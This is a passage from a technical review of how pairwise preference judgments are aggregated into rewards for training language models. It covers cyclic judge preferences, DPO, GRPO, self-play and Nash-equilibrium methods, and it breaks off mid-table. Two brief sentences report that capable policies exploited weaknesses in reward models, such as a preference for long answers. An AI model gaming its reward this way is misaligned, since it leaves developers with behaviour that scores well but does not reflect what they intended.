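Here π is the policy's probability of writing the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the starting model), and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score r. A response therefore scores high if training has made it much more probable than it was under the reference model.

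Suppose the developer trains on all pairs, with one verdict for each. The cycle contributes

−log σ(r_A − r_B) − log σ(r_B − r_C) − log σ(r_C − r_A).

The three differences add up to zero and −log σ is convex, so the total loss is smallest when all three differences are zero. Training on these pairs therefore pulls the scores of A, B and C together. For example, if A is ahead of both others by 1, its win over B raises its score with a gradient of size 0.27, while its loss to C lowers it with a gradient of size 0.73.

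The comparisons give A, B and C equal scores, so training on them leaves the three in the same proportions as in the reference model. If that model wrote A ten times as often as B, the trained policy does too.

With many verdicts per pair, the label frequencies approach the probabilities in the matrix, and opposing labels cancel only partly. The Bradley–Terry fit again scores A slightly above C, at 1.08 to 1.05. If the reference model writes all four equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy writes A about 53% of the time, C 38%, B 9% and D almost never. The small β turns A's tiny lead into a clear difference, even though the judge favors C when it compares the two directly.

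*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, DPO, like the Bradley–Terry fit, orders responses by their Borda score against the distribution that produced the dataset.

### What best-of-n pairs teach a reward model

Pairs that each match the best candidate with one other are a very uneven sample of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs, assuming that every response has a true reward, that there are no ties, and that the selector always picks the candidate with the highest reward.

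They start with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh sample, independent of the candidates. With unlimited data, the model learns the score

r(y) = log[P_best(y)/P_base(y)] + constant.

P_base(y) is the probability of sampling y, and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of n samples. P_best(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the share of samples no better than y and F⁻(y) is the share strictly worse. When every response is rare, the score is close to (n − 1) log F(y) plus a constant. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of n samples, the score is close to (n − 1) log[F(y)/(1 − F(y))].

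Both scores rise with F, so they rank responses in the same order as the true reward. But the gap between two responses' scores depends on n and on the policy's other responses. In the simplified case, a response better than 90% of samples scores 0.59 higher than a median response when n = 2 and 4.1 higher when n = 8, corresponding to win probabilities of 0.64 and 0.98.

Actual best-against-random and best-against-worst pairs do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Both responses come from the same set, so the chosen one always has the higher true reward, and any two responses have the same winner whenever they are paired. Bradley–Terry can give that winner a probability of 1 only if the scores are infinitely far apart, and the loss keeps falling as the scores spread out. In the simplified case, the fresh sample is sometimes better than the chosen response, which keeps the scores finite.

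If the developer limits the size of the scores, the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as n grows. The average squared difference between them is at most a constant divided by n − 1 for best-against-random and shrinks exponentially for best-against-worst.

### Choosing n

A larger n widens the gaps between scores roughly in proportion, so the reward model can make larger errors without reversing the order of two responses. But it also makes the comparisons less varied. Nearly every pair contains one of the very best responses, and best-against-worst pairs also contain one of the very worst, so the model trains on few comparisons between middling responses.

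Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to UltraFeedback prompts, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Training on 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was more accurate than n = 8 by up to 10%, but no such reversal appeared with the Llama responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when preference labels are scarce and a small n when they are plentiful.

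This advice treats picking the best of n as one label, which is reasonable if a person can pick the best of several images at a glance, but a pairwise judge needs more than one comparison when n > 2. The paper gives log₂ n, rounded up, as the most comparisons a simple tournament needs, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs with n = 16 require at least 30,720, whereas 8,192 pairs with n = 2 require 8,192. A developer who pays per comparison would therefore spend less on both judging and generation with n = 2.

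### When the selector is cyclic

If the judge's preferences are cyclic, there is no true reward, F is undefined, and the reward model has no correct order to recover. In the simplified case, the score log(P_best/P_base) still exists, because that result requires only that the chosen and rejected responses be independent. It now measures how often the selection procedure picks a response relative to how often the policy writes it.

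Suppose the policy writes A, B and C equally often, and the developer samples three responses and selects one. There are 27 equally likely draws:

- In 21 draws, at most two different responses appear, and the judge's verdicts settle the winner. A, B and C win 7 draws each.
- In the other 6, all three appear, and the aggregation rule decides.

Borda picks A in all 6, which gives A 13 wins in total and B and C 7 each. The reward model therefore scores A above both by log(13/7), or 0.62, and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.65. The judge, however, prefers C to A with probability 0.65. Under maximin or Kemeny, C gets the same lead, and with random brackets all three scores are equal. So the scores depend on the developer's aggregation rule as well as the judge's preferences.

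Labels can also contradict each other when each pair consists of the best candidate in a set and a random other candidate from the same set. Borda picks C from a set containing only A and C, but picks A when the set also contains B. The dataset can then include both C over A and A over C, which is impossible if the selector follows a true reward.

### Rewards for a whole group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, converts each candidate's reward r_i into an advantage:

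Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the version that *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses for a language model that plays Go, the policy maximises the average, over all responses and tokens, of

min[ρ Â_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the KL term is the usual penalty for drift.

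The aggregation rule enters only through r_i. The table shows the advantages in the example under several rules, with an ordinary ranking for comparison.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins, if the verdicts formed the ranking A, B, C, D | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Share of wins, actual cycle | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Average win probability | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.66 | −1.71 |
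| Matches won in a knockout, with A against D and B against C first | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Topological consensus, dropping C's win over A | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −1.60 |

With yes/no verdicts, A, B and C each win two of three comparisons, so they receive the same advantage, and the policy learns only to avoid D. If the group contained just A, B and C, each would win half its comparisons and every advantage would be zero. The prompt would then affect the policy only through the KL penalty.

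A knockout breaks the tie by chance. *Tournament-GRPO* gives a response one point for each round it wins. In the bracket above, C gets no points, the same as D, although C would have beaten the winner. Over all three brackets, A, B and C average one point each, so repeating the tournament restores the tie. *Tournament-GRPO* repeats its tournaments up to eight times per prompt, reshuffling the responses in each round.

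To compute their consensus rewards, Liu and colleagues drop the verdicts that contradict their ranking and subtract each response's remaining losses from its remaining wins. Their ranking method places D last, but A, B and C tie at the next step. An even cycle of three contains no evidence about which verdict is wrong, so something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program lists the responses, has to decide which comes first.

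Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Three responses with average win probabilities of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as if their averages were 1, 0.5 and 0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters. A nearly even cycle can therefore push the policy as strongly as a clear ranking. If the differences are noise, their effects should mostly cancel over many updates, but a consistent difference would keep moving the policy in one direction.

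### Win rates depend on the policy

Each response's opponents in a group are other samples from the policy. The expected win-rate reward of a response y is therefore

E[P(y beats y′)], with y′ drawn from the policy.

This is a Borda score in which each opponent is weighted by how often the policy generates it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also defines the Borda score as the expected result against a randomly drawn candidate. The earlier *Adaptive Sampling for Coarse Ranking* (2018) describes Borda reduction, which compares an item with a random opponent and gives it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the item's average reward is its Borda score.

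Few papers on group training name their aggregation rule. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), a paper on generating memes, is an exception. It ranks the candidates in each group by what it calls Expected Borda Count.

Opponents stay the same throughout DPO training on a fixed dataset but change with every update in online training, so the same response can earn a high reward early in online training and a low one later. Every win is another response's loss, so the group's average win rate is always ½ and cannot show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* likewise warns that its reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, and evaluates its policies on a separate benchmark instead.

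### How a policy could chase the cycle

If the judge's preferences are cyclic, opponents that change during training can keep the policy from converging. Suppose the policy produces only responses A, B and C. The table gives each response's expected win rate against three mixtures of them, counting a match between identical responses as half a win.

| Current policy | A | B | C | Highest reward |
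|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.525 | 0.188 | 0.612 | C |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 0.420 | 0.524 | 0.507 | B |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.805 | 0.468 | 0.451 | A |

When the policy mostly produces A, C earns the highest reward because it beats A. Training makes C more common until the policy mostly produces C, and then B earns the most because it beats C. Once B dominates, A earns the most because it beats B. Each update correctly favours the response that does best against the current policy, but the policy still returns to where it began.

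A simple model of training shows the path. Let the probability p_i of each response change at the rate p_i(w_i − ½), where w_i is its current win rate. Then

0.127 log p_A + 0.238 log p_B + 0.635 log p_C

stays constant. The weights are the probabilities in the maximal lottery, and the rate of change of this sum is the lottery's win rate against the current policy minus ½. That is zero, because the lottery breaks even against A, B and C. The policy therefore moves in a closed loop around the lottery and never gets closer to it.

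Actual training may not complete the loop. In the model, starting from 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, B falls to about 0.08% before it recovers. A group of 16 samples would then include B only about 1.3% of the time. Training cannot reward a response that the policy does not sample, so the policy could stay at C. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy would also dampen the cycling. Because a policy may see each prompt only a few times, the loop would probably require A, B and C to be styles of response that recur across prompts.

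No published training run appears to show a policy going round a cycle. The calculation shows that win-rate rewards allow this if the judge's cycle is real and stable. If the cycle is noise and the averaged preferences form a ranking, one response beats all the others, and the policy in this model converges on it.

### Pairwise rewards in industrial training

Several companies describe pairwise rewards in their own model reports. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI uses them for tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. The model compares its own responses in pairs against a set of written criteria, called rubrics, and ranks them. The description of this step names no aggregation rule, though any ranking must break the cycles somehow. The training algorithm then minimises the average of

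(r_i − r̄ − τ log[π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)])²,

where r̄ is the group's average reward, π_old is the policy before the update and τ controls the step size. The target is to multiply each response's probability by exp((r_i − r̄)/τ). If the rewards were win rates, small steps of this kind would follow the simple model above.

NVIDIA has changed how it compares responses from one version of Nemotron to the next. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it sampled 16 responses per prompt. Comparing all 120 pairs would have taken too much compute, so it arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next, for 16 comparisons. The judge gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and rated the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The pair rating broke ties between helpfulness scores. A response's basic reward was the average of its scores from its two comparisons,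 and NVIDIA then added adjustments that favoured short responses.

A ring of more than three responses cannot reveal a cycle of three, because no three responses all meet one another. Its order also affects the rewards. If we count wins in the four-candidate example, each of the three possible rings has a different winner:

| Ring | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Wins for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
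| A–B–C–D–A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A–B–D–C–A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A–C–B–D–A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

NVIDIA's helpfulness scores reduce this effect, because a good response can lose narrowly and still score well. However, a response's reward can still depend on its two neighbours.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports comparing all pairs of responses to each prompt to get a better training signal, and combining the scores in the same way. The reward then no longer depends on the ring's order and resembles a Borda score, with helpfulness points in place of win probabilities. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses a larger pairwise judge because NVIDIA found that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model. That judge also produces two scores and a ranking, but only the overall scores serve as rewards.

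In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaced the ring with a fixed opponent for training its chat model. The judge compares every response with one answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate rubrics. Shopee, an e-commerce company, also uses a reference answer as a fixed opponent when it has one. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a response gets a reward of 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

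Comparing every response with the same fixed opponent rules out cycles in the rewards, since each response gets one number from one comparison. It also stops the target from moving with the policy. But the choice of opponent then determines which member of the cycle gets the highest reward. If the reference answer resembled A, the policy would earn the most by writing C, which beats A with probability 0.65. With a reference like B, the highest reward would go to A, and with one like C, it would go to B. B would also get the highest reward against a weak reference like D, because it beats D by the widest margin, even though A beats B with probability 0.90.

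## What is learned when training aims at an equilibrium instead of a winner?

A policy rewarded for beating its own responses can cycle without settling. Some researchers therefore treat training as a game and aim for its equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the four-candidate example, that policy is the maximal lottery, which mostly chooses C but sometimes A or B. Language models trained this way often score higher on benchmarks, but much of the gain seems to have other causes. Few researchers have checked whether the trained policies mix their responses.

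### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the scalar reward model with a pairwise judge and look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that the judge prefers a response from π to one from π′. This is the same two-player game that defines the maximal lottery, except that each player chooses a policy. For a single prompt, the solution is therefore the lottery, which wins at least half the time against every opponent.

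The usual way to find such an equilibrium is to train two models against each other, which is often unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one model is enough. If both players start with the same policy and follow the same update rule, the symmetry of the game keeps them identical, so a developer can train one policy against its own responses. One update of their method, self-play preference optimization, works as follows for a single prompt:

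1. The policy writes several responses.
2. The judge compares every pair.
3. Each response y gets a reward r(y), its average margin against the others (the probability of winning minus the probability of losing).
4. The update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η r(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The reward is a win rate on a different scale, so group training with win-rate rewards already takes roughly these steps. Suppose the policy starts by writing A, B, C and D each 25% of the time, and η is 1. The expected rewards are 0.150 for A, 0.135 for C, 0.065 for B and −0.350 for D. After one update, the policy writes A 28.5% of the time, C 28.1%, B 26.2% and D 17.3%, which follows the Borda order. Later rewards depend on these updated probabilities, and once D is rare, the probabilities start to move around the cycle.

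### The average policy and the last policy

Swamy and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training. Their update is a "no-regret" rule, meaning that no fixed response would have done much better over the whole run than the policies did. A policy's average margin against itself is zero, so no fixed response can have had a large average margin against the successive policies. That average equals the response's margin against the average policy, so nothing beats the average policy by much, and the bound on this margin shrinks as training continues.

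The last policy has no such guarantee. If only A, B and C remain, each update moves the policy slightly away from the lottery. The KL divergence between the two changes by log Σ π(y) exp(η r(y)), which is never negative because the average reward is zero.

Using the average policy would require storing many past models, so Munos and colleagues change the game to make the last policy converge. Each player pays a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from a reference model μ. The new game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

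π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y beats π*)/τ).

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. It forms an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference model, in proportion to π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. It calculates each response's win probability against this opponent.
3. It starts from the opponent's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(η × win probability), and rescales.

After T updates with a suitably decreasing step size, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this worst-case bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The proof assumes exact updates to the probability of every response. For language models, Munos and colleagues approximate these updates with a gradient method.

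### What the penalty changes

The table shows the equilibrium in the four-candidate example when the reference model writes every candidate equally often. The first row shows the policy that does best against the reference model with no penalty applied.

| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against the reference model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equilibrium, no penalty | 13% | 24% | 63% | 0% |
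| Equilibrium, τ = 0.01 | 14% | 21% | 64% | 0% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 31% | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 1 | 27% | 25% | 27% | 21% |

A small penalty barely changes the lottery, while a large one keeps the policy close to the reference model and even preserves D. With τ = 0.1, the policy can be beaten, since the judge prefers C to its responses with probability 0.54.

The first row is the Borda winner. A developer can choose a target between the Borda winner and the equilibrium by changing the opponent the policy trains against. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a setting in the gradient version of Nash-MD that runs from 0, where the policy plays against itself, to 1, where it plays against a fixed policy. The fixed opponent keeps training close to the available data, while self-play makes the result depend less on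 where the data came from.

### When is the equilibrium mixed?

If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium without a penalty always chooses it. If no response does and there are no ties, Liu and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. These all belong to the top cycle, but the equilibrium can leave out some of the cycle's members. In one of their examples, four responses form a single cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero.

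They also calculate how often each case occurs when m people independently rank n responses and the majority decides each pair. People rank either completely at random or by the Luce model, in which each person builds a ranking from the top and picks the next response with a probability proportional to its weight. For a fixed panel of at least three people and weights within fixed bounds, two results follow as n grows:

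- The probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. No reward model can then agree with every majority preference.
- The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three people this is 1/√n, so four times as many responses halve the probability. With an even number of people it is 1/n.

Cycles are still rare when there are few responses. Three people who rank three responses at random produce one only 5.6% of the time.

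These cycles are real preferences if the m people are everyone the developer wants to satisfy, but they are sampling noise if the m people are a sample from a larger population. Under the Luce model, a random person ranks response i above j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), where w_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry model, so for any fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore a reason to be cautious about small annotator panels, but it isn't evidence that a large population has cyclic preferences.

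Liu and colleagues conclude that training on a scalar reward tends to collapse to one response, while equilibrium training can preserve minority preferences. This comparison applies when the KL penalty is close to zero. With a larger penalty, both methods produce mixtures, as DPO did in the previous section.

### First experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested whether self-play finds a mixed equilibrium in problems small enough to check. Three groups, each with a consistent ranking of three options, together produced cyclic preferences. Self-play learned almost exactly the right mixture for a range of group sizes. Training on a reward model typically settled on a single option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model on new comparisons.

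In a second test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot on a plane. They divided the directions around the starting point into slices, made each slice lose to the next one around the circle, and rewarded distance from the starting point within a slice. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles around the starting point. This directly shows a policy cycling while its average approximates the equilibrium, though the policy is not a language model.

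Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. Self-play did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model, winning 48.9% of comparisons against it. A policy trained against a mixture of itself and the starting model, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model, won 59.8% against the reward-trained policy and beat all 13 other policies in the comparison.

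A policy trained to beat the fixed starting model won only 14.8% of comparisons with the reward-trained policy. It also did worse at its own goal, beating the starting model 94.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for self-play and 99.0% for the reward-trained policy. Its training seems to have worked less well, perhaps because a policy that wins nearly every comparison gets little information about how to improve, so the 14.8% result doesn't show that a fixed opponent is the wrong target. Munos and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a comparison of equilibrium and reward-based training, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

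### Why several criteria break the minimax argument

A developer may want a policy that wins at least half its comparisons on every criterion. Suppose response X is always more accurate than Y, Y is always clearer than X, and identical responses each win half the time. If the policy always writes X, an opponent who writes Y wins every comparison on clarity. If the policy writes each half the time, an opponent who writes Y wins 75% of the comparisons on clarity, and one who writes X wins 75% on accuracy. No policy can guarantee a win rate above 25% on both criteria. But a policy chosen after the opponent's strategy is known could copy that strategy and win 50% on both.

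The order of play matters here because the opponent chooses the criterion as well as the response. With a single criterion, either player can go first and both can still secure a win rate of ½. The opponent's extra choice also makes the game asymmetric, so the proof that a policy can train against itself no longer applies. A developer can restore the symmetry by combining the criteria into one score with fixed weights, but a high score on one criterion can then hide a low score on another.

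Zhang and colleagues, in *Back to Blackwell*, propose a different target, the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. It is the policy π with the highest value of

min over criteria k and opponents π′ of [P_k(π beats π′) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

The second term penalizes the opponent for departing from the reference model, so the opponent gains from departing only if it does sufficiently better against π. A large β keeps the opponent at the reference model, so with one criterion the target is the Borda winner against that model. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the maximal lottery over responses that the reference model can write.

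The penalty also makes a second trained model unnecessary, because a formula gives the best opponent for each criterion:

π′(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) exp(−P_k(π beats y′)/β).

This opponent is the reference model with extra weight on the responses that the policy struggles to beat.

### The PROSPER algorithm and its results

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, PROSPER, approximates this target. For each prompt, it does the following:

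1. It samples responses from the current policy and the reference model, and a judge compares them on every item of a checklist written for that prompt.
2. It estimates the policy's result against the best opponent on each item and picks the item with the worst result.
3. It scores each response by its win probability on that item against the reference model's responses, with extra weight on those that the policy struggles to beat.
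4. It trains the policy by least squares, so that the change in the log of the probability ratio between two responses matches η times the difference in their scores.

If the least-squares step is accurate enough, at least one of the policies during training comes close to the target.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen3-14B as the judge. Their main baseline, RLCF, scores each response separately on every checklist item and combines the scores with weights chosen by another language model. They also tested two simplified versions of PROSPER, one in which the judge gives a single verdict on the whole checklist and one in which the opponent is always the reference model. GPT-5-mini judged the benchmark responses.

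| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The full method raised scores by 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and 18.3 on AlpacaEval. Using separate criteria accounted for 5.0 of the Arena-Hard points but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, where the single-verdict version scored slightly higher after correction for length. The adaptive opponent added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.2 on AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement remains without it. The average over five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

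The comparison with RLCF is weaker evidence about the effect of training toward an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser for both methods, but RLCF's judge evaluates one response at a time, so part of the difference may come from pairwise judging.

### Self-play with a changing preference model

Huang and colleagues combine self-play with their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds a ranking term and a cyclic term. They change the balance between the terms during training, so that the policy first learns general quality and then finer preferences. In iteration t, the log-odds are

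(1 + λ/√t) × ranking term + (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic term.

They prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the full model as t grows. But their experiments use λ = 1 and only three iterations. The cyclic term's weight is 0 in the first iteration, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranking term's weight is still 1.58 at the end. Training therefore stops long before it reaches the game the theorem describes, and they evaluate the last policy instead of the average.

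The table shows the results after three iterations with preference models based on Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Preference model in self-play | AlpacaEval, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Gemma | MT-Bench, Gemma | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | MT-Bench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
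| Bradley–Terry | 40.1 | 40.9 | 8.08 | 40.6 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| General Preference Model | 40.3 | 42.1 | 7.70 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
| Hybrid, fixed balance | 43.0 | 43.6 | 8.11 | 40.6 | 44.6 | 8.21 |
| Hybrid, changing balance | 44.8 | 46.8 | 8.24 | 41.9 | 44.7 | 7.86 |

The changing balance beat the fixed one in five of the six comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.2 points on the first two benchmarks. But self-play with a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences, produced 60% to 93% of the full method's gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

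Huang and colleagues also reversed the schedule with the Llama model, using only the cyclic term in the first iteration. The final AlpacaEval score was 38.7, lower than with the other schedule but still 5.5 points above the starting policy. This is further evidence that the trained cyclic term contains part of the ranking, because a purely cyclic term would contain no information about general quality.

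### Separate rewards for each dimension

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the General Preference Model in online training with a variant of GRPO. The method treats each pair of the model's coordinates as a dimension of quality. In each dimension, it averages a response's scores against the other responses in its group and normalises the averages as GRPO does. It then combines the normalised values into one advantage per response, using weights that depend on the prompt.

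The method also tracks how much of the variation in scores comes from each dimension. If one dimension starts to dominate, the method lowers its weight and raises the KL penalty. This dominance can occur when a policy exploits a weakness such as a preference for long answers.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval with three pairs of coordinates and 44.2% with one pair. GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 41.9%. Umer and colleagues describe the one-pair version as equivalent to GRPO with a scalar reward, but even one pair can represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The ability to represent a simple cycle therefore came with a gain of only 2.3 points over GRPO, and the two additional pairs came with a further 12.3. Normalising all dimensions together lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and turning off the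 control of dominant dimensions lowered it by 3.7.

This method doesn't clearly aim at an equilibrium either. It uses a kind of Borda score against the current group on each dimension, and the paper doesn't prove that training converges to a policy that no other policy can beat.

### Does the lottery preserve errors?

If a cycle is caused by noise in the judgments, a policy that mixes the responses in the cycle appears diverse because of those errors. If C is really the best response in the example, the equilibrium policy produces a worse one 37% of the time.

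Supporters of equilibrium training can reply that the judge's random errors average out, because the equilibrium depends on its average preferences and self-play collects new verdicts at every update. When one response clearly beats all the others, Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play finds it faster than it finds a mixture, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. The averaging argument does not apply to a trained judge that repeats the same mistake every time.

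Noise can also slow learning. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some verdicts at random, self-play matched reward-model training on some simulated control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. They explain that a reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, and suggest that a trained pairwise model might help self-play in the same way.

Scalar rewards don't remove the problem, because they turn a small error into a complete change of winner. Lowering A's chance of beating B from 0.90 to 0.86 changes the Borda winner but moves C's share of the lottery only from 63% to 61%. Munos and colleagues make the same argument about a population split into three nearly equal groups, where a tiny change in the groups' sizes reverses a reward-trained policy's choice but hardly affects the equilibrium.

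### Do the gains come from online training or more judging?

Equilibrium methods usually collect new responses during training and compare many pairs, and either practice could improve a policy even if the preferences contain no cycles. Huang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry results support this explanation, as does a test by Swamy and colleagues in which performance consistently fell when they stopped updating the reward model partway through training. Swamy and colleagues also suggest that reward-based training could approximate the equilibrium on average if the developer updated the reward model often enough on new responses. In that case, the two approaches would differ less than their names imply.

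Umer and colleagues' scalar baseline was also trained online, but it ended 14.6 points behind. The General Preference Model processes each response only once, as a scalar model does, so extra judge runs don't explain that gap. PROSPER's fixed-opponent version also uses online sampling and the same judge as the full version, but scores 1.6 to 4.2 points lower. That difference is the cleanest available estimate of what an adaptive opponent adds for a language model, although it comes from one 7B model and the main results have no margins of error.

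### Is the trained policy actually mixed?

Swamy and colleagues compared the learned mixture with the exact equilibrium in their three-option problems. For language models, Munos, Zhang, Huang, Umer and their colleagues mainly report win rates and benchmark scores, which do not measure how a policy divides its probability among responses to one prompt.

An equilibrium policy can even score lower on a benchmark than a policy that is not at equilibrium. AlpacaEval compares each response with one from a fixed opponent. If that opponent wrote A, a policy that always wrote C would win 65% of the time, while a perfect equilibrium policy would win exactly 50%.

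Varied responses would not prove that training reached the equilibrium, because a KL penalty and ordinary sampling also produce variety. A researcher could sample many responses to the same prompt, group them by type, and compare their frequencies with the lottery calculated from the judge's verdicts. The researcher could also freeze the trained policy and train a new one to beat it. At an equilibrium without a penalty, the new policy could not win more than half the time. Both tests should use the deployed model's sampling settings, because always taking the most probable response reduces any mixture to a single response.

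## Does changing the aggregation rule change the trained policy?

Policies trained with different aggregation rules often get different benchmark scores, but no published experiment shows that the treatment of cycles causes the difference. In the closest test, rewards that remove cycles beat win-rate rewards by 1.3 points, a gap small enough to be noise. Other experiments report gaps of five or six points, but the rules they compare differ in ways that would affect scores even if the judge never produced a cycle.

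### How topological consensus rewards work

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, proposed removing cycles from a judge's verdicts before each training update. Their revised paper, *Voting with the Graph*, calls the result topological consensus rewards and compares it with more alternatives. For each group of responses to a prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair. Each win becomes an arrow, and a tie leaves the pair unconnected.
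2. A greedy procedure orders the responses. It moves any response that beats none of the others to the end, and any that loses to none to the front. If there is no such response, it moves the one with the most wins minus losses to the front. It then repeats this with the responses that remain.
3. The method drops every verdict that contradicts the order.
4. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO then normalises.

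In the four-candidate example with yes/no verdicts, D goes last and the program chooses arbitrarily between A, B and C. If it picks A, the order is A, B, C, D, and only C's win over A contradicts it. Without that verdict, the rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −3 for D. If it picks B or C instead, it drops a different verdict and gives the candidate it picked the highest reward. Because the method ignores probabilities, it could drop A's clear win over B as easily as B's narrow win over C.

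Dropping a verdict lowers its winner's reward by one point and raises its loser's by one. With no verdict dropped, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and −3. Averaging over the three possible choices of which verdict to drop gives the same rewards, so in an even cycle of three the method only adds random differences, which should cancel out over many groups.

The method can help more when a single error creates several cycles. Suppose the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, but the judge wrongly prefers response 4 to response 1. The responses' wins minus losses are then 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the first two tie, as do the last two. Dropping the wrong verdict gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which restores the correct order.

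The greedy procedure doesn't always find that verdict. Responses 1 and 2 tie at its first step, and if it picks 2, the other three form a cycle with one win each. It may then produce the order 2, 3, 4, 1, which puts response 1, the best, last and discards its two correct wins. An exact search for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts would avoid this. The earlier version of the paper describes such a search for groups of up to ten.

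### Seven rules with one judge

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO under seven aggregation rules. The training prompts were 1,000 Chinese and English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the judge was Qwen3-32B. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, averaged over five random seeds. Plackett–Luce is a model of rankings that reduces to Bradley–Terry for pairs.

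| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.6 |
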